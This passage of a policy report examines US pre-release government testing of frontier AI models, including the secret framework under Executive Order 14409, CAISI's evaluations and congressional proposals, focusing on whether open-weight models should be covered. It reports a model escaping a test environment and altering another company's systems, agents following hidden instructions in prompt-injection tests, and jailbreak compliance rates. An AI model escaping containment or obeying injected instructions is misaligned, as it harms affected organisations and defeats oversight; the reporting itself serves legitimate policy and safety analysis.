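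Loke and Casper see mistrust as the other obstacle. China values open models partly because they weaken the effect of US chip controls, and US officials worry about losing their lead. Either side might use safety standards as a trade weapon. If the US used a safety finding to justify sanctions, Chinese experts would probably share less at the next meeting.

The autumn talks produced a channel for communicating about AI incidents but few public commitments. The two governments announced the channel in September, along with a dialogue on AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In October China's commerce ministry cited the dialogue in demanding that Washington lift its restrictions on Chinese AI companies. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails"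 but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

None of these reported results is specifically about open models. Even without a wider agreement, the two governments could start by running the same safety tests on gpt-oss-120b and K3 and comparing the scores. The weights of both models are already public, so neither government would have to reveal a secret model.

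## US government testing before release and whether it should cover open models

Any government can test an open model once its weights are public. To test it earlier, officials need either the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access. The United States has chosen cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers show the government their most capable models before release. The programme officials built on the order reportedly excludes open models.

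### What the order provides

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It never mentions open weights. It describes a procedure that a developer would go through roughly as follows:

1. Security agencies run classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
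2. The developer can ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

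Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although press reports usually describe the period as a review before public release. The public may have to wait longer.

The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Separate agreements partly fill this gap. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the Commerce Department arranged in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for biological and chemical risks as well as cyber abilities.

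The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or publishing new models. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who later warned of regulatory capture, pushed for this clause. He also got the testing period shortened to 30 days and kept the programme voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The clause limits only what officials can do under that section of the order. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5, and the company switched the model off worldwide.

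The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves agencies' technical roles unclear. It also warns that the programme could miss important models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define "covered" narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

### Whether the programme excludes open models

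The order gave officials until 1 August to design the programme, which they call a framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said they finished on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders know its contents only from people who attended briefings.

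Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that, according to several sources, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models "once they've been released". Testing open models before release would not conflict with that provision, so officials could include them by changing only the definition.

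Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had already told companies at the same briefings that they might add open models to the framework. A week later, a White House official went further, according to 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of WIRED's reporting. The official expected the framework to cover open models within months, once those models reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

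No such change appears to have been announced by early December. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question. The exclusion is well supported, since several outlets reported it independently and an official described it as the current position. But the framework is secret, so officials could have changed it without the public knowing.

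In cybersecurity, at least one open model may already have reached the level the official described. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in its simulated attacks. But Kimi's Chinese developer has little reason to submit its models to a voluntary American programme. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Changing the definition would mainly affect American developers.

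### Removable safeguards

One argument for exempting open models from government testing is that testing them is pointless. A model might pass because it refuses dangerous requests, and a criminal could then remove the refusals in minutes.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) points out that people can also remove a closed model's safety features, by fine-tuning it or distilling it into another model. But the comparison is limited because the operator of a closed model can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job or close the customer's account, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

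A stronger answer is that the order's tests measure what a model can do, which matters even more when nobody can rely on its safeguards. Evaluators can remove the model's refusals before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the model still fails at hacking, it matters much less that its safeguards are easy to remove. If it succeeds, officials know roughly what capabilities every attacker will soon have.

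It is harder to say what officials should do about a bad test result. Anthropic or OpenAI could add filters to a closed model or limit who may use it. The developer of an open model could delay releasing the weights, publish a weaker version or keep the model closed, each of which has drawbacks for the developer. Under a voluntary programme, it could also ignore the result.

Even so, the test could help people who have no influence over the developer. If Mozilla had learned a month before GLM-5.3's release that the model could turn published security fixes into attacks, it could have used that month to speed up the delivery of Firefox's fixes. The order is meant to give trusted partners this kind of head start. They need it more when the model is open, because the developer can't limit attackers' access after release.

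The best argument for including open models is that nobody can control the weights after release, so finding a problem the day before is far more useful than finding it a week later. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting version 1.2 from tests that apply to 1.1, since 1.1 is the only one Meta could withdraw after release.

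However, passing a test before release would not show that a model was permanently safe, and companies could become less careful if they treated a pass as a government guarantee.

### Small firms and foreign rivals

A second argument for excluding open models is the cost of compliance. During the 30 days, a developer has to store the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of who uses it and limit its own employees' access, according to Axios. Anthropic and Google can afford this more easily than a start-up that planned to publish the weights anyway. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that precautionary rules do disproportionate harm to open development. It says some proposals in Congress would go much further, making it a crime to upload or even download certain models.

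Few small firms would bear the cost if officials kept the threshold high. People briefed on the framework expected it to exclude many companies with less advanced systems. A university or a non-profit such as Ai2 would have nothing to submit. A small company that did reach the threshold would struggle to comply, but the government could pay for the test and lend it secure computers. The security rules could also end once the weights were public, as they do under the EU's Code of Practice.

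Delay is a more serious drawback. On 3 December the best American open model trailed the leading closed ones by 177 days, compared with 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a review held up every American open release by 30 days and Chinese developers faced no delay, that 84-day difference would grow by more than a third, to 114 days. The real effect would probably be smaller, because officials could test a nearly finished model while the developer prepared its documentation and software. But officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, which leaves less time for testing and preparation to overlap.

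Tech Brew suggests that this rivalry is the main reason for the exclusion, since leaving out open weights might encourage American companies to publish more of them. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build American open-source models. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that fear of open models gives ground to China.

But exclusion may also put American open models at a disadvantage. According to WIRED, some officials worry that if only closed models can get official approval, businesses will avoid open ones even when they are cheaper. That could discourage the American companies the exclusion was meant to help. A developer that wanted to reassure a bank or hospital might welcome a government test. The simplest solution would be to let open developers apply on the same voluntary terms as closed ones, which would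 not require anyone to delay a release.

### Giving some people access first

Developers already release some open models in stages, without any American programme. Moonshot waited 11 days after announcing K3 to publish its weights, and Z.ai waited 14 days with GLM-5.3. A 30-day review would roughly double the longer wait.

If a developer sells access to a model before publishing its weights, evaluators can start testing it as ordinary customers. They can measure what the model does with its safeguards on and look for jailbreaks, but they can't retrain it, so they may underestimate what an attacker could do with it. To test retrained versions, they need the weights before the public gets them.

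Anthropic used a similar approach for a closed model in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The R Street Institute argues that this restriction controlled one model while the ability spread elsewhere. It reports that within weeks the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same code with older open models. Aisle compared its method to "a thousand adequate detectives", with many models searching in parallel.

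This weakens the case for holding back any one model, because attackers may be able to do the same thing with several weaker ones. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, since it is easier to find a flaw in code where someone else has already reported success. But it does expose a problem with testing each model alone, because officials could decide that none needs a review even though several working together would exceed the threshold.

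### What CAISI can test without the developer

When a developer does not take part in testing before release, officials can still download its model's weights afterward. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has done this with Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks covering general performance as well as security.

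In two of its security tests, CAISI found large differences between DeepSeek's R1-0528 and the leading American models. In the first, it gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid hostile instructions in the material they worked with. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models. In the second, testers used a common jailbreak, and R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

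These figures can help a company choose a model for its products. If a travel agency's assistant reads web pages, someone could hide an instruction in a page telling it to send customers' details elsewhere. The first test suggests that R1-0528 would be more likely to follow that instruction. A company that still chose R1-0528 would know that it needed to run its own filters.

The figures apply much less to criminals who run the model themselves, because they can retrain gpt-oss until it hardly ever refuses, as OpenAI's own researchers did. The difference between 94 and 8 per cent would then largely disappear for open models. To compare dangerous ability, testers would first have to remove the safeguards from every open model. They would also have to keep American open models separate from closed ones, because averaging the two can make a difference in how companies release their models look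 like a difference between countries.

Officials presented the results in a way that made this confusion more likely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the comparison as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI. But a weak defence against jailbreaks does not show that a developer planted a backdoor or that its government can see users' data. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* used the results in a similar way, mentioning them in the same passage as political content rules, jailbreaks and reports that several Chinese models write less secure code for some users than for others. The reported difference in code security comes closest to a hidden flaw, and outsiders can check for it by sending a model the same programming task with different descriptions of the user.

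CAISI's later assessments of GLM-5.2, K3 and GLM-5.3 ranked the models by cyber ability. Such rankings are more useful for deciding whether defenders need to hurry, but CAISI published the one for GLM-5.3 almost three weeks after the model's weights were released.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) observes that open weights can make a model easier to evaluate and harder to control. CAISI can retrain an open model, examine its internal activity and publish what it finds without the developer's approval, none of which it can normally do with a closed model. But without access before release, CAISI can't see what the developer removed from the training data or start testing until the weights are public. Including open models in pre-release testing would therefore mainly give CAISI more time and information about training.

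### What the proposals would ask of an open release

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models by early December, none of which had become law. Transformer's survey of them that month, *The strongest AI bills yet*, explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what else they require:

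- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before they released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people.

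The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes attaching a condition to the antitrust protection that the largest AI companies are seeking from Congress. The companies want this "safe harbour" so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, companies that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute argues that developers now choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are one-off events that they can't plan around.

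Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, prefer a tiered system in which more capable models face stricter release conditions and, in some high-stakes fields, only verified users can get the weights.

Suppose that Millrace, a fictional American start-up with 40 employees, plans to publish the weights of a model called Heron on 15 March. Heron solves 12 per cent of a set of difficult hacking tasks in its original form and 58 per cent once testers remove its refusals. The best open model already available, a Chinese one, solves 52 per cent with its refusals removed, and the best closed model solves 80 per cent with its safeguards off. The table assumes that Heron is advanced enough for the three bills to apply and that they would treat open and closed models alike.

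| Arrangement | What happens to Heron | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Present voluntary framework | Millrace publishes it on 15 March without a review | Officials can't retrain it until everyone has the weights |
| FRONTIER Act | The government evaluates it and can block it | Millrace has no binding federal standard to prepare for |
| MONITOR Act | Millrace must wait for approval | Officials can't take an approval back once people have the weights |
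| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside Millrace before release | Millrace might be liable for copies it no longer controls |
| Manhattan Institute's safe harbour | Nothing, unless Millrace wants antitrust protection | The trade reaches only companies that want the protection |
| Tiered release | Verified security companies might get the weights first | One of them could leak the weights |

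Under any of the three bills, the decision on whether to block Heron would depend on whether the regulator judged it by itself or against the Chinese model. Heron solves 58 per cent of difficult hacking tasks, which by itself may look too dangerous to publish. But that is only 6 percentage points more than the Chinese model, so blocking Heron would deprive American hospitals of a domestic model and do little to hinder attackers. If a bill doesn't specify which comparison to make, the most important decision is left to whoever holds the office.

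Like SB 1047's rules on release, a requirement for approval could in practice be much stricter on open models even if it were written the same way for open and closed ones. The regulator could not correct a mistake after an open model's release, so it would probably demand more proof from Millrace than from the developer of a closed model.

Liability is harder to apply. Suppose a modifier turns Heron into an agent for booking deliveries, and the agent breaks into a supplier's website to change an order. The fault might lie in Millrace's training, the modifier's changes or the permissions the deployer gave the agent. If Millrace always had to pay, it might stop publishing weights. It would be fairer to hold Millrace responsible for behaviour that also occurs in the unmodified model and that reasonable tests would have found. The safety record would then be evidence of what Millrace had tested.

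Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If open models kept trailing closed ones by only three to seven months, the best open models by then would probably be more capable than the best closed models on the day the act passed.

The Manhattan Institute's trade is the only one of these proposals designed to produce more open models. Its risks would depend on how soon companies published the weights. If a company published each model's weights a year after launch, and open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, comparable open models would already have been public for five to eight months. The release would then give attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. It would still give businesses an American alternative, though perhaps not one good enough to draw them away from newer Chinese models. Publishing after three months would add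 more risk but offer businesses a more attractive model.

Tiered release would help most if the verified users needed the model for defence and had good security. The licence would have to forbid them from sharing the weights, so Heron would not be an open model while the restriction lasted. Verification also favours established firms over independent researchers, who have found many of the known weaknesses in models' safeguards. Millrace could reduce both problems by restricting Heron for a fixed period, such as 30 days, and then publishing the weights unless the early users had found something serious.

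### What stands in the way of joint testing

Secrecy makes it harder for developers to cooperate with the programme, because a company that has not seen the framework can't tell whether its next model would qualify. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that a coalition of left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nvidia, which publishes open models but also sells chips to other developers, did have staff at the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics warned Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

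In Mitchell's article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmarks, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. But he saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. The government could publish the definition of a covered model, the timetable, the security rules and the names of the agencies involved without revealing any test questions.

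Officials also need money and experienced engineers to run worst-case tests of open models. The order expands a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists but provides no new money. Axios reported that reviews would involve officials from various parts of the administration rather than a single office. This could bring in useful expertise, but a start-up may not know whom to ask, and different agencies may want different things. CAISI would be the obvious place for a permanent team because it already knows how to test open models.

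CAISI's independence is now in doubt. In November PBS NewsHour's *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House is also managing a trade dispute with China and trying to promote American open models. Even an accurate finding that a Chinese model is dangerous, or that an American one is safe, will persuade fewer people if they suspect the evaluators were under pressure. CAISI could limit this damage by publishing its methods so that other laboratories can repeat its tests on the same weights.

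Companies have their own reasons to distrust government testing. MacCarthy considers the programme voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten export controls against companies that don't take part. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Fable 5 affects companies' willingness to comply. A developer might fear that showing officials a dangerous ability would give them grounds to stop the release. It would be more willing to share bad results if officials said in advance how they would respond.

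The administration is divided. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described a 120-day task force in which some members support reviews of models and others fear that regulation would slow development and reduce competition. The task force's co-chair, Scott Kupor, and other officials hope that outside audits reported to company boards can substitute for much government oversight, because the audits would have consequences under securities law. Securities law would put much less pressure on a non-profit such as Ai2, which has no shareholders, and on developers based in China.

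Antitrust law is another obstacle because it restricts what competing developers may agree to. Developers could probably share a description of a new jailbreak with little legal risk, but agreeing to delay releases or keep certain models closed would be much riskier, since customers might pay more or have fewer models to choose from. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption for such cooperation but welcomed guidance from regulators.

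Small open developers have particular reason to be wary of a broad antitrust exemption. Large companies could use joint safety standards to make open releases too expensive, and antitrust law is one of the few protections against this. A narrow exemption for sharing test methods, attacks and incident reports would cover most of what companies need for joint testing. Companies could also avoid much of the antitrust problem by each working separately with a government laboratory. If the laboratory found that the same attack worked on Heron and on a rival's model, it could warn both developers without either having to discuss its plans with the other.
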